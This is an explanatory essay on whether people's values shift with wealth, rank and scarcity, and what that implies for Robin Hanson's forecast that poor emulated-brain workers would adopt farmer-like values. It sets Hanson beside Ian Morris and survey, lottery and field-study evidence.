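# Emulated brains, trained AI models and the human link between wealth and values

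## What does it mean to say that people's values follow their economy?

In surveys of values, people in poor countries tend to put more weight on religion, conformity, hard work and trust in authority, while people in rich countries put more on self-direction, tolerance, leisure and pleasure. Many social scientists suspect that wealth itself explains some of this difference, so that people's values depend in a regular way on their wealth, their rank and how secure their livelihood is. *Economy-value link* is a short name for this dependence.

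When a human worker's income falls until it only just covers the cost of staying alive and fit for work, the worker's values plausibly change somewhat. Whether an artificial worker's values would also change may depend on how engineers made it. If they copied a human brain, the copy should include whatever makes humans respond to poverty. If they trained a neural network on data, it would respond that way only if something in the training produced the response. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts a future with copied brains and predicts that poor artificial workers may go back to the values of poor farmers, but the AI industry has meanwhile built trained networks.

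### Two kinds of artificial worker

An emulation, or em in Hanson's shorthand, is a computer model of one particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then build a model that processes signals according to that record. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the em would respond to the same inputs in nearly the same way as the original person. It would remember that person's childhood and laugh at the same jokes, and a manager could persuade it to take a job. Nobody has made one from a human brain, but Hanson guessed that the first would arrive within roughly a century.

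Ems multiply by exact copying, and all the copies descended from one scanned person form a copy clan. Since an employer can get another good worker for little more than the price of the hardware, Hanson expects competition to push pay down to a subsistence wage, just enough to cover the computer hardware, energy and cooling that keep an em running.

Engineers build a trained model from data rather than by copying a particular person. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit the data. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chat assistants, goes through two broad stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict human text by guessing how passages continue, and the procedure corrects its guesses over an enormous quantity of writing. In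 post-training, engineers use examples and feedback to shape it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Its persona is the character it enacts, including its manners and professed opinions, and a prompt can often set a different one. The model has no ancestors who went hungry, but its training text contains a vast record of how people talk and behave when they are hungry, comfortable or newly rich, so it might acquire some of the human response through that text.

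### Fixed traits and response rules

Two neighbours both buy the cheapest bread in the shop. One is thrifty and would buy it on any income. The other is short of money this year and would be back at the good bakery within a month of a pay rise. We couldn't tell them apart by watching them shop, and a survey asking how much they care about saving money might not distinguish them either. To find the difference, we would have to change their incomes and see what they buy.

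The thrifty neighbour has a fixed trait, while the other has a response rule, which is a disposition to adopt different priorities or behaviour in different circumstances. The difference matters a great deal once minds can be copied. A copy of the thrifty neighbour will be thrifty wherever it runs, but a copy of the other will spend or save according to the wage its new employer pays. Someone who had met the original only in a bad year would wrongly predict how the copy would behave in a good one. "Human values" in an artificial mind could therefore mean either the priorities some people happen to have now or the rules that produced those priorities from the lives they have led.

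### Hanson's account: farmers under pressure

Hanson divides human history into three eras of economic growth, each with a fairly steady doubling time. Foragers, who lived from a few million years ago until about 10,000 years ago, doubled their numbers roughly every 250,000 years. Farmers and herders doubled theirs about every 1,000 years. The industrial economy, which was fully under way a few hundred years ago, has doubled about every 15 years. The first two figures are for population and the last is for production. Population tracked the economy in the first two eras because incomes stayed near subsistence, so extra output soon supported more people. Output outgrew population by a wide margin only in the industrial era.

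Each way of making a living came with its own way of behaving. Foragers wandered in bands of perhaps 20 to 50, enforced norms against bragging, bullying and hoarding big game, and spent a lot of time on music, stories and art. Farmers settled in villages, owned land and people, fought wars, and did harder, duller work. They prized self-control, self-sacrifice and courage in battle, disciplined their children more, and disapproved more of sex outside marriage.

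Hanson then cites surveys of living people, whose values vary along two main, largely independent axes. One runs from small-family values, which stress resources, dominance and achievement, to community values, which stress humility, caring and dependability. Hanson associates the first with the United States and the second with Russia. Community values are more common where people grow rice, where disease is heavier and where farming began earlier. His forecast makes little use of this axis. The other axis runs between poor and rich nations. People in poor nations put more weight on conformity, security, marriage, religion, patriotism, hard work and trust in authority, and people in rich nations on individualism, self-direction, tolerance, pleasure, nature and leisure. Within a country, people with values nearer the poor-nation end are called conservative, and those with values nearer the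 rich-nation end are called liberal.

Hanson's central claim is that subsistence farmers had values like those of today's poor and conservative people, while foragers' values were closer to those of the rich and liberal. He calls these farmer values and forager values. *Two Types of People*, an earlier post on his blog Overcoming Bias (2010), describes farmer types as people who believe in good and evil and in powerful gods who enforce norms, and who accept human authorities, including hereditary elites. The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib in 2016 that income and conservatism hardly correlate, and Hanson grants that wealth is only one cause of liberal attitudes.

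Hanson uses human nature to explain why rich modern people would resemble foragers, who owned almost nothing. Humans spent most of their evolution as foragers, so forager behaviour feels natural. Farming required behaviour that felt wrong, and ten thousand years was too short for genes to adapt fully. Farming societies therefore relied on culture, including strong pressure to conform and religions with moralising gods, to get people with foragers' instincts to act like farmers. In Hanson's view, rich people feel less of this pressure and drift back toward forager behaviour.

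The last step is the weakest, as Hanson acknowledged. In another Overcoming Bias post, he called it "a gaping hole" in his hypothesis that nobody could readily say why the pressure should weaken as people get rich. He then explored two possible reasons and developed one of them, fear of death, in *Fear Made Farmers*, a post of October 2010. A norm has force when breaking it could bring serious harm, whether from an angry god or from neighbours who refuse their help. A family one bad harvest away from starving finds such threats easier to believe than a family with savings does. Hanson drew on terror management theory, a line of psychology experiments in which reminders of death make people cling harder to their culture's norms. According to the summary he quoted, there had been more than 175 such experiments, though researchers have since had trouble replicating the basic effect.

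Wealth also lets people do more to impress others. Americans spent 2% of national income on education in 1900 and 8% when Hanson wrote, while medicine's share rose from 4% in 1930 to 18%. He thinks a good part of that spending impresses others much as art and generosity did in a forager band. Work is his big exception. Industrial employees accept more ranking and more detailed orders than most farmers would have, because their incomes depend on it.

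In 2026 Hanson tried a rough test of the idea in *Staying Like Foragers* on Overcoming Bias. He asked three language models to find 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods since 1400, and to score each change as a move toward forager style, toward farmer style, or neither. Among the changes that the models could classify, 89% in the last century were moves toward forager style, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% between 1400 and 1726. He would expect roughly this pattern if growing wealth were causing the shift. The evidence is weak, however, because the same models chose and scored the changes, and they may largely be repeating what modern commentators say about modernity.

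Hanson calls the present the dreamtime, a brief period when wealth lets people behave in ways selection would not sustain. His main example is fertility. In farming societies richer people tended to have more children, but now they have fewer children and grandchildren. He argues that such behaviour cannot last without tight worldwide control of reproduction, because the people and cultures that do leave descendants will come to make up the population. He therefore expects living standards to eventually return to near subsistence, the level at which almost all humans lived until about 200 years ago.

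Hanson applies this reasoning to ems. An em economy requires much behaviour that would seem strange to a forager, and it pays the typical worker close to subsistence. This "suggests", he writes, that the em era "may" reverse the recent liberal trend, and that ems "may" have more farmer-like, conservative values. He was just as careful in his 2010 Overcoming Bias post, *Forage vs Farm Future*, where he wrote that low em incomes "might help" fear-based enforcement of norms to catch on. There he focused more on farming's methods than on its morals. Farming had pushed foragers rather quickly into quite unnatural lives, and he thought the devices it used, such as religion, honour and politeness, might help people adapt again. Religious ems, for example, might better accept being deletion when a more efficient version of themselves came along. A commenter doubted this, arguing that religious people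 are not conspicuously calm about death and that some expect damnation. Hanson hedges less in the summary that opens *The Age of Em*, where a single "likely" covers a long list of adjectives for how ems will differ from people today, including "religious", "married" and "work-oriented".

In Hanson's history, poverty alone does not produce farmer values. Foragers also lived near subsistence, for far longer than farmers did, and by his account they had forager values throughout. He argues that poverty makes people easier to frighten, and that how fear changes their values depends on what the people around them demand. The response rule therefore requires both material insecurity and a culture that exploits it. A subsistence wage would make ems insecure, but whether they would also develop churches, codes of honour and threats of shunning is a separate question. Hanson thinks they might, because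 em groups would compete and some would find such things useful.

### Morris's account: values that pay

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris gives a similar account with a different cause. He argues that the way a society captures energy limits which forms of organisation can work, and that each form favours some values over others. He also finds three systems, which he compares on hierarchy and violence. Foragers value equality over most kinds of hierarchy and are quite tolerant of violence. Farmers value hierarchy and are less tolerant of violence. Users of fossil fuels value most kinds of equality and are very intolerant of violence.

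Morris's account matches Hanson's pattern on hierarchy, where farmers differ from both foragers and modern people, but not on violence, where modern people differ more from foragers than farmers did. Hanson holds that forager groups did not make war, although individuals were sometimes violent, and he expects further wealth to bring less war and less cruelty. Readers of his blog argued with him at length about forager violence. If Morris is right, "a return to forager values" describes only some of what industry changed.

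Farming is the clearest example of how Morris thinks an economy shapes values. Foragers can rarely fence off wild plants or store a large kill, and anyone who resents a would-be chief can leave the band. Farmers have fields, houses and wells to hand down, so inheritance becomes a matter of life and death, and men who want to be sure of their heirs start policing the sexual conduct of wives and daughters. Threshing, grinding and baking can be done at home beside small children, so men plough and women stay near the house. Harbours, roads and temples take more labour than kinship or wages could supply, and Morris concludes that forced labour was functionally necessary to farming societies. He argues that over several thousand years the more efficient societies replaced the less efficient, and both men and women came to regard the arrangements that prevailed as just.

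None of this requires human nature to change. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2022) published as *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, Morris said that flows of energy don't make anyone a different moral being but "start rewarding different kinds of behaviour". He thinks a few core concerns, including fairness, the prevention of harm and a sense of the sacred, are part of human biology and recur everywhere. But what counts as fair varies. To a forager it means treating everybody the same, while to a subject of the pharaohs it meant treating people according to their differences, which were obvious and enormous. This is an example of a response rule, in which people share a concern but act on it differently depending on their setting.

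So Hanson and Morris disagree about what modern liberal values are for. Hanson sees them as a luxury that people always found congenial and can now afford, and he thinks they are making our civilisation less fit to survive. Morris sees them more as a practical way to raise output. In his account, countries that brought women into the workforce and widened the vote made more productive use of their coal and their people than countries that did not, and others copied them. Hanson's reasoning implies that an em's values would depend mainly on its income, while Morris's implies that they would depend on which way of organising ems gets the most done with the energy available. If loose teams of equals did best, Morris's logic would point to egalitarian ems even on a subsistence wage, and if strict command did best, it would point to obedient ones, however well paid.

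*Fueling Value Change* (Ranalli, 2016) accepts that competition can favour the values that fit a society's setting, but argues that Morris is wrong to single out energy as the feature that matters. Athens and Venice showed some strikingly modern attitudes long before anyone burned much coal. Morris attributes this to the extra energy that sea trade brought in. Ranalli finds it simpler to say that a trading society, whatever its energy supply, leaves room for individual initiative, lets people rise and needs law that answers to its citizens. He also asks where new values come from, since competition can only select among values that somebody already holds. He suggests that a drive to dominate and a resistance to domination are both part of our evolutionary inheritance and reappear in every era. The question of origins is relevant to ems because the values available at the start would be those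 the scanned people brought with them.

### Three channels

"Values follow the economy" can describe three different processes. Adults may change their values when their circumstances change. Young people may develop different values because they grow up in different circumstances. Or some types of people, and some cultures, may outcompete others, so that average values change although no individual's do. In an Overcoming Bias post on how people come to take the forager or the farmer side, Hanson combined versions of these processes, naming differences in cultural adaptation to farming, genetic adaptation to it, and present wealth.

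Adults can adjust quickly. Morris recalls going to Kenya as a graduate student, determined not to behave like a colonial anthropologist with underpaid locals to carry his things. He and his companion could not fend for themselves, so they hired local women to fetch water and cook. He took this to illustrate his thesis that "each age gets the thought it needs". In his review *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Pitetti (2017) argued that Morris had lived off the cheap labour of poor countries in England too, and that Kenya only made him see it. As in the example of the two neighbours and their bread, a change in conduct may mean that a value has changed, or that the old rule has received a new input.

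Formation in youth is slower and has a more lasting effect. Morris notes that most foraging societies teach children the value of sharing early and repeatedly. Hanson thinks that putting young elites together in schools created youth cultures, which have driven rapid change in core values for the past century. Values formed this way respond to conditions in childhood and then stay mostly fixed. A woman who grew up hungry may keep a full larder all her life, even when she no longer needs to.

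Competition can spread values without anyone changing their mind. Farming replaced foraging partly because farmers were more numerous and better at war, and Morris's efficient societies pushed out the others in much the same way. Hanson seems to have had this channel in mind for ems too. In the comments on *Forage vs Farm Future* at Overcoming Bias, a reply that appears to be his says that he was asking "what kinds of ems win" and that em culture can have a mix of forager and farmer origins.

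A brain scan copies only what the brain holds, so it would preserve some of the three channels better than others. A rule by which adults adjust is in the adult brain, so it should carry over, along with whatever a lifetime has done to its settings. A scan of an adult captures the result of formation in youth but not the process. An em population could grow for a long time from a few childhoods, because one em can live through a youth and thousands of copies can then remember it. Competition depends on who makes copies of whom and who pays for the hardware, which a scan doesn't capture. A scan also leaves out the priests, neighbours and landlords who kept up the pressure on farmers. It includes memories of them, but an em economy would have to supply its own.

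A trained model has no adult brain to inherit from, so anything resembling adult adjustment has to come from its training text or later feedback. Training is the closest thing it has to an upbringing, and developers repeat it, with changes, for each new model. Competition requires only variety and unequal success, and both arise when developers choose which models to keep and customers choose which to pay for.

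The channels also lead to different predictions about how ems would respond to higher pay. Suppose the typical em did turn out to be dutiful, devout and obedient. If ems had become that way by adjusting to poverty, a rise in pay should make them less so. If the clans of dutiful people had left more copies than the rest, a rise in pay would change their values very little.

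## Do people's values really change with wealth, rank and scarcity, and is the response evolved?

An employer could raise its ems' pay to learn why they are so dutiful. Nobody can run that experiment on a nation, so social scientists have studied the question in humans using surveys, lotteries, harvests, recessions and an episode of Chinese farm policy. These methods test different channels. Comparisons of rich and poor countries combine the effects of adults' circumstances, their upbringing and their whole culture. Studies of lottery winners show only how adults adjust, because the winners had already grown up when they won.

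### Rich countries and poor countries

The largest source of evidence is the World Values Survey. Its researchers have questioned national samples on subjects such as religion, authority and politics since 1981, and by 2010 they had covered countries with almost 90% of the world's population. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, used three waves of the survey, covering 65 societies. They found that economic development was associated with a systematic shift away from absolute norms and toward tolerance, trust and participation. They also found that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past left an imprint on values that development did not remove.

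Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, place each country on a map with two scales. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride, obedience and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, such as autonomy, rationality and a secular outlook. The second runs from survival values, such as order, economic security and conformity, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, trust and participation. In the surveys of 2005 to 2007, all the high-income countries ranked high on both secular-rational and self-expression values, and all the low-income and lower-middle-income countries ranked low on both. Hanson's axis between poor and rich nations looks like the diagonal of this map.

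Countries seem to move along the two scales at different times and for different reasons. In Inglehart and Welzel's account, a country that leaves farming for industry becomes more secular, but also more bureaucratic and hierarchical. Emphasis on self-expression grows later, when the economy shifts from factories toward services and knowledge. They attribute this later change to two causes. People who grow up taking survival for granted can attend to other things, and people whose jobs require judgment get used to thinking for themselves. In rich countries the two causes arrived together, so researchers can't easily separate their effects in the surveys. In Hanson's em economy, most ems would have the second cause without the first, because they would do mentally demanding work for subsistence pay.

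Countries also change slowly. Their scores in successive waves of the survey correlated at .95 on the survival scale and .92 on the traditional scale, which makes these attitudes about as stable as income per head. People in nearly all rich countries moved toward self-expression over the period, but the countries kept nearly the same order. Inglehart and Welzel argue that the changes can still reverse when an economy collapses, as in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain in the Great Depression and most of the Soviet successor states in the 1990s. Hanson expects ems to earn far less than the people they descend from, and these collapses are the closest modern parallel to that fall in income.

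None of this proves that wealth causes the values. Inglehart and Welzel say that their correlations suggest causal links, which they do not try to demonstrate. They also discuss work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who concluded that neither development nor democracy causes the other and that both reflect lasting features of each country's history. Similarly, whatever made Sweden rich might also have made Swedes tolerant.

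In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) proposes two hypotheses to explain how prosperity changes values. The scarcity hypothesis is that nearly everyone wants freedom and autonomy, but people give priority to their most pressing needs, so the hungry put food first. The socialisation hypothesis is that people's basic values largely reflect the conditions they grew up in and change little in adulthood. Together they predict that values will follow prosperity with a delay of fifteen or twenty years, as people who grew up in prosperity reach voting age.

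Inglehart adds that people's values depend on how secure they feel, and that the welfare system and the general mood affect this as well as income. This is a problem for the inference that ems would have farmer values because they are poor. Hanson himself argues that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or sudden death, and that employers could assure them of a comfortable retirement. On Inglehart's theory, workers this safe might keep the values of secure people even on very low pay.

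### Does a person's own income matter?

Caplan objected that income and conservatism hardly correlate, and he added in his Econlib review that rich people and rich societies are "more socially liberal but more economically conservative". Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had just cited studies on the culture and wealth of nations and explained in some detail which kind of conservatism he meant.

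Both men could be right, because a pattern among countries need not hold among the people inside them. Assuming that it does is known as the ecological fallacy. Inglehart and Welzel defend the use of national averages but accept this warning. In their data, nationality explains far more of the variation in these attitudes than education, occupation, income, gender or region does. Highly educated Americans have basic values closer to those of less educated Americans than to those of highly educated Europeans. So a rich American might be hardly more liberal than a poor one, even though Swedes on average differ enormously from Pakistanis.

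Hanson's reply answers Caplan, but it also changes what Hanson's forecast depends on. If the link between wealth and values holds mainly between nations, it probably works mostly through things a whole nation shares, such as schools, churches, welfare systems and neighbours' opinions. Cutting one worker's pay would then have little effect on that worker's values. An em city would have none of the short lives, unsafe streets or widespread farming of today's poor nations. This weakens a reply Hanson could make, that the em economy would resemble a poor nation because nearly all ems would be poor.

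### Adults who come into money

Political scientists have often found that people with high incomes tend to vote further right. We can't tell from this correlation alone whether money moves people to the right, since ambitious or self-reliant people might both earn more and vote that way. Studying lottery winners helps because luck decides who gets the money.

Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, used a British survey that interviewed the same people every year and asked about their politics and, from 1997, their lottery winnings. Britain suits this kind of study because roughly two thirds of adults gamble on a lottery. The researchers placed each respondent on a seven-point scale, from very strong support for Labour, the main party of the left, to very strong support for the Conservatives. They then compared each person's politics in years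 of larger wins with the same person's politics in years of smaller wins. This removes the influence of anything constant about the person, such as personality or upbringing. The result comes mainly from 541 wins of £500 or more, by 422 people.

After a win of that size, people moved about 0.13 points to the right, compared with wins under £100. That is less than a tenth of the scale's standard deviation, and a little under half the difference that went with completing A-levels, the exams at the end of British secondary school. Larger wins went with larger shifts. When the researchers split the data by period and by region, the shift was still to the right, ranging from 0.08 to 0.18 points. Among people who had not favoured the Conservatives the year before, 13% of those who won nothing switched to them, compared with nearly 18% of those who won more than £500. Rising household income also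 went with a stronger belief that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth.

The survey did not record how many tickets people bought, so people who began gambling more in the same year that they moved to the political right, for some other reason, could distort the result. Powdthavee and Oswald checked the reverse direction and found that supporting the Conservatives did not predict a win the following year. They were not certain why the effect was much larger among men. The survey also recorded few very large wins, and it is odd that £500 would change anyone's politics, since it hardly changes their position as a taxpayer. Powdthavee and Oswald describe an earlier American study by Doherty, Gerber and Green, who interviewed about 340 lottery winners once each. Those winners were more hostile to inheritance taxes than a comparison group, but the evidence of a difference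 on redistribution in general was only marginal.

Powdthavee and Oswald also built a small model of why a windfall might matter. A voter gets satisfaction

$$V = g\,v(P) + (1-g)\,u(y(1-t))$$

where $P$ is the amount of public services, $y$ is the voter's income, $t$ is the tax rate that pays for the services, and $g$ is the weight the voter puts on services rather than private spending. The functions $v$ and $u$ turn services and after-tax income into satisfaction. A more left-wing government raises both $t$ and $P$. A windfall raises $y$, and this pulls the voter in two directions. The same tax rate now costs more pounds, but each pound matters less. If a 1% rise in income reduces the value of an extra pound by less than 1%, the extra cost wins and the voter moves right. If it reduces that value by more than 1%, the voter moves left. A closing footnote in the paper states the condition the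 other way round, but the algebra requires this version.

In this model, the winner's tastes never change, since the weight $g$ and the two functions are the same before and after the win. The person votes differently because the same rule is applied to a higher income. A copy of such a person would shift back to the left if its income fell.

So the evidence from adults contradicts the simple story that money makes people liberal, at least on tax and redistribution, and it does so in the way Caplan's remark would suggest. The lottery studies don't test the values Hanson cares most about, since we can learn little from party support in Britain about whether the winners prayed less or became more relaxed about sex and obedience. Party support is also a noisy measure. People who lost their jobs appeared to turn right too, and Powdthavee and Oswald suspect they were protesting against the Labour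 government of the time.

### Adults who run short

A sudden shortage of money might have a stronger effect than a small windfall. Mani, Mullainathan, Shafir and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, studied 464 sugar-cane farmers in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. These farmers get most of their income once a year, at harvest, so the same household is poor in the months before it and much better off in the months after. Before the harvest, the farmers did worse on abstract reasoning puzzles and on a task that requires people to hold back an automatic answer. The researchers think this is because money worries leave less of the mind free for anything else.

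Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, looked for the same effect by randomly assigning low-income American households to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The households surveyed before payday had less cash, but they did no worse on the tests of thinking, were no more or less willing to take risks, and made decisions of the same quality. They differed only in being more impatient about money, and this difference disappeared when they chose when to do a tedious task rather than when to receive a payment.

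Someone with an empty bank account has a good reason to prefer fifty dollars today to sixty next month, and that reason disappears on payday. If scarcity had made these people more impatient in general, we would expect them to have put off the tedious work too, but they didn't. The payday result therefore looks like another case of the lottery model, in which preferences stay the same and circumstances change. It doesn't refute the Indian study, because a cane farmer waits a year for income and a wage earner waits a week or two, but it does make it less likely that ordinary shortage of money changes how people think.

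Some psychologists have tried to produce the effects of scarcity in experiments, for example by having volunteers recall or imagine a time when they lacked something. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated twenty published experiments of this kind in *Empirical Audit and Review and an Assessment of Evidentiary Value in Research on the Psychological Consequences of Scarcity*. Some of the results held up well and others clearly failed. These findings should lower confidence in the claim that a brief reminder of poverty changes people's priorities, but they are much weaker evidence about real poverty that lasts for months.

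None of these scarcity studies measured values in Hanson's sense. The Indian farmers might have scored worse on puzzles before the harvest without being any more devout or obedient. There is little evidence that adults become more conservative about religion, sex or authority when money runs short, and the best of it comes from the yearly European surveys in which Inglehart followed whole generations.

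### What people grow up with

In 1970 researchers asked people in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to choose the most important goals from a list. Inglehart classed people as materialists if they chose fighting rising prices and maintaining order, and as post-materialists if they chose protecting free speech and giving people more say in government decisions. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, but post-materialists were slightly more numerous among those aged 18 to 25.

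There were two possible explanations for this. People might become more materialist as they age, in which case the young of 1970 would eventually answer like their grandparents and society's values would stay the same. Or each generation might keep the values of its youth, in which case society's values would change as older generations died. To find out, Inglehart combined surveys from almost every year between 1970 and 1997 with two more from 1999 and 2006, and tracked groups of people born within the same ten or twenty years.

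Over 35 years no generation became more materialist overall, and most ended slightly more post-materialist than they began. Hard times, especially inflation, pushed every generation toward materialism for a while, but each returned to its former level when the economy recovered. In the six countries together, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in the early 1970s. By 2006 post-materialists were slightly ahead, largely because the older generations had died.

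In these surveys, adults adjusted to the current economy, as they would under a response rule, but the adjustment was temporary and did not close the large gaps between generations. The lasting change came as people who had grown up comfortable replaced people who had grown up poor.

The shift then stalled. The two youngest generations, born from 1966 onwards, were no more post-materialist than those born in the two decades before them. Inglehart argues that security had stopped rising because growth brought little extra income to most households, governments cut welfare and many young people could not find work. This fits his view that security matters more than national income, but he proposed the explanation after seeing the data.

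Some critics who analysed the same kind of European survey found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers. They found that education explained why younger people scored higher, and that the only economic conditions that mattered were those at the time of the interview. If the critics are right, Inglehart's generations differ because more of the young stayed in school longer. Wealth would still play a part, since rich countries can afford more schooling. But the lesson for copied minds would change, because an em with a university degree would have the values of its classmates even if it came from a poor family.

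*The Preadult Origins of Post-Materialism* follows the preferences of German siblings over two decades, using what they still have in common as adults as a rough measure of how their shared home affected them. The shared environment before adulthood had lasting effects on the stable part of their preferences. Shared poverty explained only a little of this, and parents also passed their own post-materialism on to their children. Siblings share genes too, so upbringing can't account for all of their similarity, but the result supports the part of Inglehart's theory about formative years more than the part about scarcity.

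Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2014), in *Growing Up in a Recession*, found a clearer effect of hard times. Recessions have hit different regions of the United States in different years, so people of the same age could enter adulthood in different economies. Those who lived through a severe regional recession between the ages of 18 and 25 were later more likely to think that success in life depends on luck rather than effort, to favour more government redistribution and to support parties of the left.

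These Americans moved left after hardship, and the British lottery winners moved right after a windfall. On taxes and redistribution, then, insecurity seems to push people left and wealth seems to push them right. But Inglehart finds that insecurity pushes people toward what Hanson calls conservative views on order and conformity. Anyone who forecasts that poor ems will be "more conservative" therefore has to specify on which issues. The evidence would fit ems who want both strict rules and a generous welfare state.

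### What people do for a living

Morris argued that a society's values depend on how it organises its work. Three relevant studies of small communities compare people with very different livelihoods rather than very different incomes.

For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd, Bowles and colleagues ran economic games in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers a share to another, and if the second player refuses the offer, both get nothing. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the Lamelara of Indonesia, whose whale hunts need large crews and careful rules for dividing the catch. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation beyond the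 family. Players' personal circumstances explained very little of the variation in offers, which matches what Inglehart and Welzel found about income within countries. With only fifteen societies, however, a few unusual ones could have a large influence on the results.

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one already owns it, and many researchers had suspected it was innate. Apicella and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* with the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. They gave each participant one of two similar items at random, then offered to swap it for the other. Without the effect, about half should accept, since about half would have received the item they liked less. About half did swap in isolated camps, but only about a quarter did in camps with more contact with markets and tourists. The researchers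 did not assign people to camps, so those who like owning things may have moved closer to the market. Still, the isolated foragers showed no sign of the effect, so it is unlikely to be a fixed part of human nature.

The study with the strongest design was done in China. Farmers who grow paddy rice have to share water and labour with their neighbours, while wheat farmers can manage more independently, and some psychologists believe this is why people from rice regions are more collectivist. But rice and wheat regions also differ in climate and history. *People Quasi-Randomly Assigned to Farm Rice Are More Collectivistic Than People Assigned to Farm Wheat* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) compared two state farms that were nearly identical apart from the crop. The government had assigned people to them in a way that had little to do with who they were. The rice farmers were less individualistic, favoured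 a friend over a stranger more strongly, and were more inclined to group things by their relationships than by abstract categories.

These differences formed within about a generation, too quickly for genes or the slow replacement of one culture by another to have produced them. People must have adjusted as adults or raised their children differently. The differences came from the crop rather than from one farm being much richer, which favours Morris's mechanism over Hanson's. However, they are differences in community values, which Hanson's forecast largely leaves aside.

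### Rank

A person can gain wealth without gaining rank if everybody else gains as much. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the lower income and higher rank. Respondents cared much less about rank when the choice concerned vacation time, and more when it concerned attractiveness or a supervisor's praise.

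The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents were not typical of people in general. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) review a much wider range of evidence in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others, which separates it from money and power. If the desire for status is a basic motive, they argue, people's wellbeing and health should depend on their status, people should work to protect it, the desire should not reduce to another need such as the need to belong, and it should appear in every kind of person and culture. They conclude that the research supports all four predictions.

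The desire for status is universal, which is good but not conclusive evidence that it is inherited. Respected people in every society get more help, better partners and a larger share of resources, so anyone who learns from experience would discover that respect is worth having. But babies and children everywhere would have to learn this very reliably, so an inherited readiness to care about status seems the simpler explanation.

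What earns status varies widely. A forager who boasts about a kill may lose standing, while a farmer gains it by acquiring land. The desire for status may thus be constant, and the values people display in pursuing it may come from those around them. There is much less evidence on whether people who rise or fall in rank come to care about different things, which is the most important question for a link between the economy and values. The Harvard respondents showed only that they wanted the higher place. A whole population can also become poor without anyone losing rank. If every em earned a subsistence wage, none would look poor beside the others. Hanson similarly argues that em poverty would not bring the shame that poverty brings in a mostly rich society.

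### Is the response evolved?

Values change too fast to be fixed traits that evolved. In Western Europe, materialists once outnumbered post-materialists four to one, and that lead disappeared in about 35 years. The two Chinese farms diverged in roughly a generation. If evolution played a part, people evolved rules for adjusting their values to their circumstances.

The best candidates for evolved tendencies are very general. One is to attend first to the most urgent need, as any creature with several needs and limited resources would do well to do. Inglehart compares his scarcity hypothesis to the economic principle of diminishing marginal utility, by which each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. A second candidate is the desire for status, and a third is the tendency of the young to absorb the norms around them and keep them, which would explain why a generation's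 values last.

Hanson's claim requires a more specific inherited response, because he expects poverty to bring back a particular set of values, including religion, obedience and hard work. No study described here isolates an inherited mechanism that turns low income into those values. Such a mechanism would also be hard to reconcile with Hanson's foragers, who were poor but did not think like farmers. The general rules could still produce farmer values in the right setting. Insecure parents who prize order would raise children in a culture that prizes it too, and ambitious people there would earn respect by being pious and dutiful. Most farmer values would then come from the surrounding culture, and people would inherit only a readiness to adopt them.

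The table gives a judgment on each driver of the link. "Institutions" here includes schools, churches, markets, welfare systems and how people organise work.

| Driver | Best-supported effect | Strength of the evidence | Likeliest place the response is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | People in richer countries are more secular, tolerant and concerned with self-expression. Adults who come into money move slightly right on tax and redistribution. | Strong as a correlation between nations, with the cause unsettled. Moderate for the small shift in adults. Weak for any effect of a person's own income on religion or obedience. | Mostly institutions and upbringing. The adult shift may need only stable preferences and a new income. |
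| Rank | People want respect in every culture studied, and many say they would give up income for a higher place. | Strong for the desire itself. Thin for the claim that a change in rank changes a person's other values. | An inherited brain mechanism for the desire, and institutions for what earns respect. |
| Scarcity | People short of cash are more impatient about money. People who grew up insecure put more weight on order and security, and people who entered adulthood in a recession favour more redistribution. | Mixed for effects on thinking, and weak for brief reminders of scarcity. Moderate for formative years, though critics dispute how much childhood poverty matters. | An inherited tendency to put urgent needs first, and upbringing for how secure a person expects life to be. |

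## Why does the Age of Em forecast rely on emulated humans?

Most of what researchers know about wealth and values comes from people who had childhoods, neighbours and schools. Hanson can apply it to artificial workers only because the workers in his forecast are copies of such people. He had two reasons for building the forecast on copies, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. First, he argues that social scientists know a good deal about human minds but would know almost nothing about a mind that engineers had designed from scratch. Second, he bets that engineers will learn to copy human minds well before they learn to design equally capable ones.

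### The argument from method

Both ideas appear in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), published more than twenty years before the book. The essay calls ems "uploads". Hanson admitted that the future is hard to predict. Space travel and nanotechnology might well arrive, he thought, but so much else would have changed by then that forecasters can't say what either would mean for an ordinary person. He thought uploads were an exception, because they would change the economy so sharply that some consequences would follow whatever had happened before.

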